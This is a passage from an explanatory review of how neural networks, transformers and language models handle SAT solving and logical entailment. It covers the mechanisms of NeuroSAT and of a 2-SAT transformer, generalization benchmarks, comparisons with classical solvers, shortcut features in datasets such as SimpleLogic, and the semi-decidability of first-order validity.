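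The semidefinite problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best. Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* that their networks sometimes did get stuck, and that different random starting vectors could lead to different solutions. In the earlier study, a single start solved 80% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, while trying 32 starts solved 89%.

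Mojžíšek and colleagues confirmed that a network trained only on satisfiability labels can produce assignments. Clustering recovered a satisfying assignment for 52% to 59% of satisfiable formulas, depending on the version of the network. They also showed that the number of broken clauses drops quickly in the first rounds and then more slowly, as it would in gradual optimization. However, the network in that test had learned from satisfying assignments, so the result is only indirect evidence about NeuroSAT. They interpret such networks as implicit MaxSAT solvers, but leave deriving the update rules from an explicit objective to future work.

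In both explanations, the network holds a tentative assignment and changes it to reduce the number of unsatisfied clauses. The explanations differ on how the network chooses the next change, and the evidence does not yet settle that question.

### An algorithm recovered from a 2-SAT network

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) tested an interpretation more directly on a much smaller problem, 2-SAT, in which every clause has exactly two literals. 2-SAT is tractable because each clause amounts to an if-then rule, and an algorithm can follow chains of these rules until it finds a contradiction or runs out of rules. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and it classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

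The transformer did not learn to follow chains of rules. Instead, Palumbo and colleagues found that it checks possible assignments in three stages:

- The first layer combines the two literals of each clause into a representation of that clause.
- In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Five variables have only 32 assignments, and some neurons respond to several of them.
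- The output is "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

They tested this interpretation by replacing parts of the network with the proposed algorithm and checking whether the final answer changed. They estimated that replacing the first layer's output with a standard representation of each clause would change at most 4.2% of answers. When they replaced everything up to the 34 neurons, the figure was at most 0.3% for a simple interpretation, in which each neuron has a list of assignments and becomes active if any of them satisfies the formula. It was at most 1.3% for a more complicated interpretation, which used a decision tree for each neuron.

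The match was weaker inside the network. The simple interpretation got at least one of the 34 neurons wrong on about 31% of formulas, and the decision trees on about 18%. The replacement also worked well only when Palumbo and colleagues set active neurons to a fixed high value. Without this adjustment, the simple interpretation changed up to 13.5% of answers. It is therefore better at explaining how the network reaches its answers than at predicting the exact activity of each neuron.

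Unlike the correlations found in NeuroSAT, these tests support a causal claim. But the algorithm they support works only for very small formulas, because it needs a few neurons to check each possible assignment. NeuroSAT's test formulas had 40 variables and so about a trillion possible assignments, far too many for a network to check this way.

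## How well do learned SAT methods work on larger and different formulas?

Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on formulas with at most 40 variables, using 26 rounds for each, but it can run on formulas of any size. On larger formulas, it kept finding satisfying assignments after hundreds and even thousands of rounds.

They also tested it on four problems about graphs, which are sets of points joined by links:

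- Coloring: give every point one of k colors so that linked points differ.
- Clique: find k points that are all linked to one another.
- Dominating set: find k points such that every other point is linked to one of them.
- Vertex cover: find k points that touch every link.

SAT can express all of these problems. For coloring, one variable might stand for "point 1 is red". Clauses then require each point to have a color and forbid linked points from sharing one. NeuroSAT solved formulas of all four kinds on small random graphs, although it had trained only on random formulas. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that NeuroSAT is not competitive with the best ordinary solvers, which can handle some practical formulas with millions of variables.

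### Larger formulas

*G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023) is a shared benchmark for such networks, with seven kinds of formula in three sizes. The easy random formulas have 10 to 40 variables and the medium ones 40 to 200. Networks trained on one size did badly on larger formulas but relatively well on smaller ones.

In *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation* (2025), Fu, Tompkins and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy for NeuroSAT's architecture. They trained it on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, using either NeuroSAT's matched pairs, which differ in a single literal, or ordinary random 3-SAT formulas near the phase transition. The table gives the percentage of test formulas labeled correctly; guessing would score 50%. Most entries are ranges because Fu and colleagues trained several networks, each on a different half of the data.

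| Variables in test formulas | Matched pairs | Random 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 | 93–96 | 95.5 |
| 40 to 100 | 65–74 | 66–83 |
| 100 to 200 | 54–59 | 54–76 |

Scores drop partly because larger formulas are harder even for a network trained on them. When Li and colleagues trained and tested NeuroSAT on formulas with 40 to 200 variables, it scored 78% on matched pairs and 85% on random 3-SAT. The networks could probably also do better than the table shows, because Fu and colleagues ran them for only 32 rounds, and NeuroSAT needs more rounds on larger formulas.

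Accuracy fell less on random 3-SAT, but this may not mean that the networks searched better. Ordinary random formulas have statistical features that matched pairs lack. Xu and colleagues' decision trees used such features to reach about 70% accuracy on formulas with up to 600 variables. A network could therefore stop finding assignments on larger formulas and still score about 70%.

### Different kinds of formula

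The next table compares results from both benchmarks for a graph isomorphism network (GIN), another message-passing design. Li and colleagues trained the GIN on the same kind of formula they tested it on. Fu and colleagues, who used the same implementation, trained it only on matched pairs. All training formulas were small.

| Test formulas | Trained on the same kind (%) | Trained on matched pairs (%) |
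|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT | 95.4 | 88–94 |
| Popularity-similarity | 97.0 | 87–95 |
| Community | 98.1 | 64–76 |
| Vertex cover | 99.97 | 56–66 |
| Dominating set | 99.7 | 55–65 |
| Clique | 97.6 | 49–57 |
| Coloring | not tested | 48–60 |
| Graph symmetry | not tested | 47–54 |

The popularity-similarity and community formulas imitate industrial ones. In popularity-similarity formulas a few variables appear very often, while the variables in community formulas form groups and mostly share clauses within their own group. A network trained on matched pairs did well on the two kinds of formula at the top of the table, but did little better than guessing on cliques, colorings and symmetries. Even so, Li and colleagues found that training on matched pairs transferred best to other kinds of formula.

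Fu and colleagues also tested 12 small industrial formulas, and average accuracy ranged from 57% to 86% depending on the training data. With so few formulas, one more correct answer raises the score by about 8 percentage points, so these figures are weak evidence about industrial problems.

Fu and colleagues counted correct yes-or-no labels, while Selsam and colleagues counted formulas for which NeuroSAT found an assignment, so the poor results on graph problems do not necessarily contradict Selsam and colleagues. Li and colleagues also trained NeuroSAT's architecture to output assignments. With this training, networks trained on small matched pairs, random 3-SAT or either imitation of industrial formulas transferred well to the other kinds of small formula. Networks trained on small graph problems did not, and transfer was limited for every kind of medium-sized formula.

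A method for repairing unsatisfied clauses can work on any formula, which may explain why finding assignments transfers better than giving a yes-or-no answer. The yes-or-no answer also depends on how strong the votes must be before the network outputs "satisfiable", and a threshold that suits random formulas may be wrong for formulas that encode clique problems.

### Properties that predict failure

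Fu and colleagues found that a formula's number of clauses per variable and the size of its backbone had the clearest effect on accuracy. The backbone is the set of variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment. If 90 of 100 variables belong to it, a search has to set all 90 correctly to satisfy the formula.

Two networks trained on small random formulas were tested on satisfiable formulas that all had 100 variables and 403 clauses and varied only in backbone size.

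| Backbone size | NeuroSAT (%) | Graph convolutional network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.1 | 91.0 |
| 30 | 84.4 | 77.6 |
| 50 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| 70 | 67.9 | 54.8 |
| 90 | 42.6 | 35.7 |

Every formula in this test is satisfiable, so each score is the share of formulas that the network labels "satisfiable", and a network that always output "satisfiable" would score 100%. The pattern fits the account of NeuroSAT in the previous section. If a network outputs "unsatisfiable" until it finds a satisfying assignment, it will mislabel the formulas whose assignments are hardest to find.

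The number of clauses per variable had a smaller effect. NeuroSAT trained on random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.7 clauses per variable, which is close to the phase transition for formulas this small. It scored 95.5% on new formulas with that ratio, 97.6% at a ratio of 3.5 and 99.4% at 6, so distance from the phase transition mattered more than similarity to the training data.

Fu and colleagues also examined properties of the formula's graph, such as modularity, which measures how clearly the graph divides into communities. For each property, they trained one network on the half of the formulas with low values and another on the half with high values. The network trained on high values often did better on larger test formulas. On random 3-SAT with 40 to 100 variables, the low-modularity network scored 66% and the high-modularity network 81%. But formulas with more variables had higher values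 of almost every property, so the advantage may have come mainly from training on larger formulas. On other kinds of formula, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Training on formulas with a high fractal dimension, a measure of self-similarity, slightly raised NeuroSAT's average accuracy but lowered GIN's.

A change that leaves the answer the same can also make a network fail. When an ordinary solver reaches a contradiction, it records a new clause to avoid repeating the mistake. These learned clauses follow from the original formula, so adding them does not affect whether it is satisfiable. Fu and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on formulas with their learned clauses added, about 16 for every 100 original clauses. The trained network correctly labeled 99.9% of random 3-SAT formulas with learned clauses, but only 50.0% of those without them. The learned clauses of an unsatisfiable formula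 record steps in the solver's proof, so the network probably learned to recognize traces of the proof.

Li and colleagues trained networks on formulas without learned clauses, then tested them on formulas with such clauses added. An ordinary solver can finish these formulas in a few steps, but the networks still failed on many of them. The researchers concluded that the networks had probably not learned the solver's method of deriving new clauses from contradictions.

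### Comparison with classical algorithms

Whether a learned method beats a classical one depends on how long each is allowed to run. Li and colleagues compared NeuroSAT, trained to output assignments, with Sparrow, a program that changes one variable at a time. When they limited Sparrow to 32 changes, NeuroSAT solved 37% of satisfiable medium-sized matched-pair formulas and Sparrow solved 2%. Without the limit, Sparrow solved all of them, averaging 13 milliseconds each. NeuroSAT averaged 8 milliseconds per formula when it processed many formulas at once on a graphics processor.

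In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) designed a more demanding comparison. They argued that earlier work relied too much on 3-SAT and on coloring with three colors, where classical algorithms succeed almost up to the phase transition. In 4-SAT, where each clause has four literals, no known algorithm gets as close. As the number of clauses grows, the satisfying assignments break up into many separate clusters, which makes them harder to find.

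The benchmark includes 3-SAT, 4-SAT, and graph coloring with three and five colors. Training formulas have 16 to 256 variables, and test formulas have up to 16,384. The 3-SAT formulas have 3 to 5 clauses per variable and the 4-SAT formulas have 8 to 10, which covers both sides of each phase transition. A solver gets credit only for an assignment that satisfies every clause.

Skenderi and colleagues trained NeuroSAT without labels or solutions. The network gives each variable a value between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause receives a score. For (not x or z), the score is

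V = 1 − x(1 − z),

which is 0 if x is true and z is false, and 1 if either literal is fully true. The loss is the sum of −log V over all clauses, so it reaches zero only at a satisfying assignment. This worked much better than training the network to reproduce an assignment found by a solver. Li and colleagues had seen the same effect, most strongly on medium-sized community formulas, where NeuroSAT solved 71% with this loss and none when trained on a solver's assignments. They suggest that a formula with many solutions gives the network no reason to prefer the particular one that the solver found.

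The other learned SAT solver, QuerySAT, proposes an assignment each round and receives the loss and its gradient as feedback. Both networks ran for twice as many rounds as the formula had variables.

One classical baseline was focused Metropolis search, which picks a variable from a broken clause, as WalkSAT does, but does not always change its value. It accepts any change that does not increase the number of broken clauses. On 3-SAT, if a change would increase that number by one, it accepts the change with probability 0.37, and if by two, with probability 0.37², or about 0.14. Simulated annealing, another baseline, can try changing any variable and accepts fewer harmful changes as the run goes on.

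The table gives the percentage of satisfiable formulas that each method solved.

| Method | 3-SAT, up to 256 variables | 3-SAT, 512 and 1,024 | 4-SAT, up to 256 variables | 4-SAT, 512 and 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5 | 71.1 | 47.5 | 15.3 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4 | 89.6 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8 | 95.3 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| Focused search | 99.98 | 99.8 | 95.2 | 98.6 |

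On the larger formulas, QuerySAT trailed focused search by 10 percentage points for 3-SAT and 39 for 4-SAT. Graph coloring gave similar results. On colorable graphs with 512 or 1,024 points, the best network solved 70% of the three-color problems and 61% of the five-color problems, while focused search solved 99% and 98%.

In these percentages, a formula counts as satisfiable only if some method solved it, and long runs of focused search found most of the solutions. Every method's score may therefore be too high, because the percentages leave out satisfiable formulas that no method solved. A formula that only a network solved would still count, so no network's successes are left out.

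Skenderi and colleagues also estimated how many clauses per variable each method can handle as formulas become very large. For 4-SAT, where the phase transition is at 9.93, the limit was 9.8 for focused search, 9.1 for QuerySAT and at most about 8.1 for NeuroSAT. The networks were also slower on 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables, averaging 15 seconds for NeuroSAT and 134 seconds for QuerySAT, compared with 1.8 seconds for focused search, not counting training time.

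### The case for learned solvers

Random formulas give a network little to reuse, so benchmarks built from them cannot test one likely advantage of learned solvers. Fu and colleagues note that ordinary solvers start afresh on each problem, while a network can apply what it learned from earlier ones. This should help most when a company solves thousands of similar scheduling or verification problems. Even on random 3-SAT, QuerySAT's estimated limit of 4.1 clauses per variable equaled that of simulated annealing.

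A network can also guide an ordinary solver instead of replacing it. It might provide a starting assignment, or predict which variables belong to the unsatisfiable core, a small group of clauses that already contradict one another. Bad guidance slows the solver but does not make its answer wrong. Fu and colleagues write that such hybrids generally do better than networks alone, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which core predictions with about 90% accuracy improved a solver's search.

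A network can predict cores accurately without having learned much. On medium-sized random 3-SAT formulas, all seven networks that Li and colleagues tested scored 99.65%. A network that assigned every variable to the core would get the same score if 99.65% of variables belonged there. Core predictions also transferred well to other kinds of formula, except community formulas, where most variables are outside the core. This suggests that the base rate explains much of the accuracy. The time a hybrid saves the solver is a better measure of its value.

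### Transformers that write out a search

Message-passing networks change many variables at once and can get stuck on an assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula. A language model can instead write down a guess, follow its consequences and backtrack if it reaches a contradiction. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh et al., 2024) proves that a transformer can solve 3-SAT this way.

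Their construction represents each clause as a row of zeros and ones, with one place for each literal. In the office example, the places stand for x, y, z, not x, not y and not z, in that order, so the clause (not x or z) is 001100. A second row marks the literals that are not yet false. If the transformer guesses that Ann is in, x is true and "not x" is false, so this row is 111011.

Multiplying the two rows place by place and adding the results gives the number of literals that could still make the clause true:

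- If the number is 0, the clause is broken, so the transformer must undo a guess. If there is no guess to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable.
- If the number is 1 and the remaining literal has no value yet, that literal must be true.

Here the number is 1, so Cy must be in. Every clause now contains a true literal, and the transformer can output "satisfiable" without assigning Ben a value. If another rule requires Cy to be out, the transformer deduces that Ann and Ben are out too. This breaks the first clause before the transformer has made any guess, so it outputs "unsatisfiable".

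Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the text, can do this calculation for all clauses at once. Seven layers are enough for any number of variables p, but the layers must become wider as p grows, so each maximum number of variables needs its own transformer. The written search may take up to p × 2^(p+1) steps, which is 42 million for 20 variables, so the construction is compatible with SAT being intractable. Pan and colleagues built the transformer for up to 20 variables and tested it on 51 sets of 2,000 formulas. It made no mistakes, and its searches took at most about 485 steps for 20 variables, far fewer than the worst case.

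They then tested whether a transformer could learn such a search from examples. They trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on 500,000 formulas, each with a search written out by a solver. One set of models was trained on formulas with 6 to 10 variables and another on formulas with 11 to 15. On new formulas in the same size range, the models gave the right answer at least 99.1% of the time, even when the formulas came from a different generator. The searches they wrote were valid at every step in 86% to 99% of cases, so they sometimes reached the right answer through an invalid step.

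Pan and colleagues' models were much less accurate on formulas with more variables than those in training. Unfamiliar variable names cannot explain this, because the names were shuffled so that all 20 appeared during training. Pan and colleagues connect the failure to their theorem, in which larger formulas need a larger transformer. But the theorem concerns one particular construction and does not prove that a transformer of fixed size must fail. Accuracy may also have fallen because longer formulas require longer searches than any in training.

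### Language models at the phase transition

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, tested general-purpose language models on about 5,000 random formulas with up to 10 variables. One version of the test presented each formula as a puzzle about a restaurant order, in which each clause was a person who likes some dishes and dislikes others. A person is satisfied if the order includes a dish they like or leaves out one they dislike. The model had to find an order that satisfied everyone or report that none existed.

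GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did well on formulas with few or many clauses per variable, but their accuracy dropped to about 10% near the phase transition. DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, was also less accurate near the transition, but it still did better there than the other four did on the easy formulas.

Guessing would produce part of this pattern, because a model that searches badly can still do well on formulas with very few or very many clauses while failing on those in between. A random assignment satisfies a three-literal clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies a formula with 10 variables and 10 clauses 26% of the time. With 43 clauses, a number close to the phase transition, this falls to 0.3%. With many more clauses, almost no formula is satisfiable, so "no solution" is nearly always right.

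R1's results are harder to explain by guessing. The other models did better on formulas with a larger share of satisfying assignments, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on that share. R1 was also nearly perfect on 2-SAT and on Horn-SAT, another tractable form of the problem. Its written reasoning often resembled a tree search with backtracking. Near the phase transition, however, it often correctly reported that a formula was satisfiable without finding a correct assignment, and at least once it reported that a satisfiable formula had no solution.

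These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show what current models can do. The formulas were also very small.

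## Do networks trained on logical entailment learn to deduce?

Statements entail a conclusion if it is true whenever they all are. Deciding whether they do is intractable in general, so a network may fail simply because the problem is too hard. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, ruled out this explanation by restricting the statements so that deduction was easy. Their networks still failed when the test problems were generated by a sampling method not used in training.

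### SimpleLogic

Every statement in the SimpleLogic task is either a fact, such as "Alice is calm", or a rule with a single conclusion, such as "If calm and kind, then brave". No statement leaves several possibilities open, as "At least one of Ann, Ben and Cy is in" would. The question is always whether one more statement about Alice follows. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, each with one to three conditions. The adjectives are arbitrary labels, so Alice can be both happy and sad.

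An algorithm called forward chaining solves every such problem. It starts from the facts and repeatedly adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions it has already established. Suppose the facts are "Alice is calm" and "Alice is kind", and the rules are:

- If calm and kind, then brave.
- If brave, then proud.
- If proud and rich, then famous.

The first round adds "brave" and the second adds "proud". The third adds nothing, because nothing establishes "rich". So "Alice is proud" follows, at depth 2, and "Alice is famous" does not. Every round except the last adds at least one adjective, so the algorithm finishes quickly.

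Zhang and colleagues used BERT, a 12-layer transformer from 2018. Before training it, they proved that it could solve the task by choosing weights for it themselves. In this hand-built network, the first layer parses the text and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. Attention gives each condition in a rule a value of at least 0.8 if the network has established it and at most 0.2 otherwise. The layer then adds up the rule's three values to get s, counting any missing condition as true, and computes

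10 × [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)].

If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the result is 1; otherwise, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. The hand-built network solved every problem up to depth 10, while the training problems only went up to depth 6. Therefore, neither the task's difficulty nor the network's size can explain a failure.

### Two samplers for the same problems

If every SimpleLogic problem were equally likely, more than 99.99% would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two samplers that give more variety:

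- Rule-priority (RP) picks the number of adjectives, rules and facts at random, then picks the rules and facts themselves. It finds the answer by forward chaining.
- Label-priority (LP) first decides at random which adjectives are true, then picks rules and facts that agree with those decisions.

Both samplers can produce every problem in SimpleLogic with a correct label. The theorem that an efficient sampler must miss some instances does not apply, because this task is tractable. Each dataset had 560,000 problems, divided equally among depths 0 to 6. The table gives accuracy in percent at each depth. LP* is a slight variant of LP that tends to provide more alternative proofs.

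| Depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP | Trained on both, tested on LP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 55.6 |
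| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 55.2 |

Each network was nearly perfect on new problems from the sampler it was trained on. On the other sampler, the RP network's accuracy fell to 57.3% at depth 6 and the LP network's to 53.0% at depth 2. A network trained on both samplers still scored only 55.2% on LP* at depth 6. The rules of logic are the same for every sampler, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT had not learned to reason and was relying on statistical features.

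### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

One such feature is the number of rules. Adding a rule leaves every existing proof valid, so with the facts fixed, a statement's chance of being provable can only rise as a sampler adds random rules. About half of the queries in RP problems with 38 rules were provable, compared with 92.7% in those with 80.

This correlation comes from logic itself, so it will appear in any dataset whose sampler does not deliberately prevent it. But its exact shape differs between samplers, so a network that learns it from one sampler's data will make bad guesses on another's.

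Zhang and colleagues tested this by discarding problems until half of the queries were provable at each number of rules, up to 80, while keeping the original mix of rule counts. Unprovable queries are rare among problems with many rules, so they had to generate 5.6 million problems to keep 560,000. A network trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on LP problems at depth 6, up from 57.3%.

The original RP network scored 95.5% on ordinary RP problems at depth 6 but 88.3% on balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the network's use of the rule count. But the network trained on balanced data also did worse on balanced problems (94.4%) than on ordinary ones (97.0%), so the balanced problems may have been somewhat harder.

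Balancing several features at once quickly becomes impractical. Among RP problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of queries were provable. Among those that also had a certain average rule length, the figure was 97.5%, and among those that had 58 rules as well, it was 99.1%. To balance this last group, researchers would have to generate at least 55 examples for every one they kept.

A more efficient method is to edit problems instead of discarding them. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, turned each problem into a near-copy with the opposite answer. For example, they added a rule that completed a proof and removed another rule with the same conclusion. NeuroSAT's matched pairs use the same idea. In RP data, Vompa and Tammet's edits reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02. The strongest correlation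 they measured, for the number of rules that conclude the queried statement, fell from 0.49 to 0.13. Editing therefore weakens many of these correlations at once, though it doesn't remove them all.

### No procedure, or a shallow one?

A network that fails on a second sampler does not solve SimpleLogic in general, but it might still have learned some deduction. For example, a network that performed three rounds of forward chaining correctly and then guessed would do badly at depth 6.

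In the table, the RP network's accuracy on LP problems starts at almost 100% and falls steadily with depth, as a shallow procedure's would. The LP network's accuracy on RP problems is lowest at depths 2 and 3 and then rises. A shallow procedure would not produce this pattern, so the LP network probably relied on features specific to its own sampler.

To investigate this, Vompa and Tammet trained much smaller transformers on RP problems up to depth 6. They changed ordinary training by letting every part of the problem attend to every other part, adding the edited near-copies to the data, and teaching the network both to answer immediately and to write out forward chaining step by step. The table gives accuracy in percent for eight-layer networks on problems with up to 30 adjectives.

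| Network | RP, depth 0–6 | LP, depth 0–6 | LP, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, immediate answer | 87.9 | 56.8 | 48.2 |
| All three changes, immediate answer | 98.4 | 85.7 | 62.7 |
| All three changes, written steps | 99.9 | 97.4 | 87.1 |

Learning to write the steps improved immediate answers the most, raising accuracy on LP problems up to depth 6 by an average of 19 percentage points. Increasing the number of layers from 8 to 128 closed the remaining accuracy gap between immediate answers and answers with written steps at those depths. A network can therefore learn to do several steps of deduction internally, but these networks did not learn to do so from answer labels alone.

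The number of layers a network needed also depended on how many conditions each rule had. At depth 5, when every rule had one condition, two-layer networks reached 84% accuracy on RP problems and eight-layer networks reached 98%. When every rule had three conditions, they reached 60% and 90%. Single-condition rules allow a shortcut, because "if A then B" and "if B then C" combine into "if A then C". Each layer can then double the length of the chain, so three layers could cover eight steps. With several conditions per rule, the number of combined rules grows too quickly for this shortcut, and forward chaining needs one layer for each round.

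Vompa and Tammet found signs of both methods when they tried reading answers from the network's intermediate layers. The answer became readable after about log₂(depth) layers with single-condition rules, and after about as many layers as the depth with three-condition rules. In networks with more layers, they could also read which intermediate statements were provable. This evidence is correlational, and they acknowledge that, puzzlingly, closing the gap took far more layers than forward chaining should need.

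Theory also predicts a depth limit. Under standard assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and reasonable width cannot solve every problem of this kind in a single pass, even though an ordinary program can solve them in linear time. Writing out the steps avoids this limit because the network then only has to learn one round of forward chaining and repeat it.

Later experiments support this explanation. In *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), György, Lattimore and colleagues trained a transformer on RP problems with written steps, and it scored 100% on RP and 99.9% on LP. Vompa and Tammet also tested open language models with about 30 billion parameters, without training them on the task. These models were near chance on LP problems at depth 2 and beyond when they had to answer immediately, but one of them, Qwen 3, scored above 90% on both samplers when it wrote out its steps.

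The training data doesn't always need to include the steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a transformer that learned to follow chains of links when training rewarded only correct final answers. It trained on problems that needed at most four steps, but it also solved problems that needed up to 11.

Networks that write out their steps can still fail on larger problems. Vompa and Tammet's network scored only 60.8% on LP problems with up to 60 adjectives and depths of 7 to 12.

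### Why covering every problem is not enough

Zhang and colleagues called their result a paradox partly because both samplers could produce every problem. György and colleagues explain why a network still need not learn the exact rule. Suppose a network must learn to compare two random 50-bit numbers, and the correct rule is either "the first is larger" or "the first is at least as large". The rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. Both rules are simple and every pair of numbers can appear in training, but any learner would need about 10¹⁵ examples to tell the rules apart reliably.

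Ordinary training on examples of a logic task can make a transformer worse at the task, even if its weights already solve it perfectly. György and colleagues cite a demonstration of this by Guy Van den Broeck, one of the SimpleLogic researchers.

They argue that researchers training systems to deduce should aim for correctness on every input. They concede that such correctness is hard to check, since confirming it for the number comparison might mean testing all 2¹⁰⁰ pairs.

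### Entailment in possible worlds

In *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of network on entailment without SimpleLogic's restrictions. They used groups of four formulas to limit the statistical features a network could exploit. For example, "Ann is in" entails "Ann or Ben is in", and "Ann and Ben are out" entails "Ben is out". Swapping the two conclusions makes both entailments false. Each formula therefore appears once with each label, so looking at one formula alone does not help a network predict the label. A network that ignored the order of the symbols scored 57% on the easiest test set and 51% on a harder one.

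The most accurate network, PossibleWorldNet, follows the definition of entailment. It generates up to 256 "worlds", each a list of random numbers, and evaluates both formulas in every world. For each world, a learned function compares the two results and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies these numbers to get the probability that A entails B. A single number near 0 brings the product close to 0, just as A fails to entail B if A is true and B is false in even one world. Evans and colleagues left the network to learn from the labels what "and" and "not" mean, and that the random numbers should stand for truth values.

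The next table compares it with the strongest other network, which also processed each formula according to its grammatical structure.

| Test set | Average number of possible assignments | Best other network (%) | PossibleWorldNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 | 77.8 | 98.6 |
| Hard | 184 | 74.2 | 96.7 |
| Big | 3,311 | 74.2 | 93.9 |
| Massive | 848,570 | 59.3 | 73.4 |

PossibleWorldNet seems to have learned to test random assignments. Evans and colleagues estimated that on the hard set, 256 random assignments would include a counterexample 97.2% of the time when one exists, which is close to the network's accuracy. This method works less well when counterexamples are rare. On the massive set, 256 assignments are only 0.03% of the average number possible, and accuracy fell to 73.4%. That set also came from a different generator, which may explain part of the drop. Testing random assignments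 reflects what entailment means, but it can miss counterexamples and so cannot prove that an entailment holds.

### Hard problems in plain English

A test written in a language that can express hard problems may still contain only easy ones. RuleTaker, an earlier benchmark of English facts and rules, can express NP-complete problems. But in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2022) ran a standard solver on RuleTaker's problems and found that at least half required no guessing or backtracking.

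Researchers made harder problems by generating random formulas near the phase transition and translating them into English. One rule might be "If carrot and not steak then apples", and the network has to decide whether some set of ingredients obeys all the rules. The researchers also built hard problems in the style of the RuleTaker benchmark. T5 and RoBERTa, two transformers trained on RuleTaker, scored 97.5% and 98.7% on the original benchmark but only 57.7% and 59.6% on the hard version.

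Richardson and Sabharwal tested whether skill transfers between easy and hard problems by training T5 on ten-variable problems from different regions and evaluating it on problems with five to ten variables.

| Training problems | Easy tests (%) | Hard tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the phase transition | 88.4 | 77.1 |
| Random mixture | 89.7 | 78.7 |
| Near the phase transition | 92.4 | 86.4 |

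Training on hard problems gave the best results, even on easy ones. This is likely because the number of rules is a weak predictor of the answer near the phase transition, so a network gains less from learning to count rules.

T5 transferred only partly to larger problems. After training on problems with 5 to 12 variables, it scored 88.5% on hard problems with 12 variables, 80.7% with 20, 72.7% with 30 and 51.8% with 50. The score at 30 variables is close to what Xu and colleagues' decision trees achieved using only statistical features.

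### Unseen combinations of familiar operators

Someone who understands "not" and "or" separately can also understand "not (a or b)". *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema, 2025) tested whether small networks, including transformers, can do this too. The networks had to output a satisfying assignment for formulas with up to five variables. With complete training data, they succeeded on 87% to 94% of new formulas.

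The researchers then trained new networks with one pattern missing from the data. To remove "not (a or b)", for example, they rewrote it as "not a and not b", which means the same thing. Most of these omissions had little effect. Networks trained without "not b" could usually handle it, because their training data included "not" applied to other variables.

Negated operators were much harder. Standard transformers failed on each of "not (a and b)", "not (a or b)" and the negation of "exactly one of a and b" when that pattern was missing from training. They often answered as if "not" were absent. Given "not (e and b)", for example, one transformer made both e and b true. Other architectures did better on two of the three patterns, but none could solve "not (a or b)". The transformers had apparently learned a separate form of negation for each operator. A limit on depth cannot explain their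 failure, because each formula has only two operators and four possible assignments.

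## Can a network tell a theorem from a false statement without a proof?

A program could in principle solve every entailment problem in the previous section by checking all possible assignments. Mathematicians also make statements that something is true of every number or of some number, and no program can always tell which of those are theorems, though a network can still guess. Early networks trained to guess mostly learned what useful proof steps look like, and language models often write convincing proofs of false statements. AI systems have made much more progress at producing proofs that a computer can check.

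### Why validity is only half decidable

First-order logic adds "every" and "some" to "and", "or" and "not". A statement in this logic is valid if it is true whatever its terms refer to. For example, "If somebody manages everybody, then everybody has a manager" is valid. The reverse, "If everybody has a manager, then somebody manages everybody", is not valid. It is false in an office of two people, Ann and Ben, who manage each other but not themselves.

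The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid statement has a finite proof that uses only a fixed set of rules. A program that checks all possible proofs, shortest first, will therefore eventually find a proof of any valid statement and stop. If the statement is invalid, the program runs forever, and an observer may never know whether a proof is about to appear.

The program could also look for counterexamples by checking every office with one person, then every office with two, and so on. This would settle the question about managers, but some invalid statements have only infinite counterexamples. Suppose that nobody outranks themselves, and that anyone who outranks a person also outranks everyone below that person. In a finite office, somebody must then have no superior. This is not true in general, because both rules hold for the whole numbers if each number outranks all smaller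 ones, yet every number has a superior because there is no largest one. Both searches would run forever on this example.

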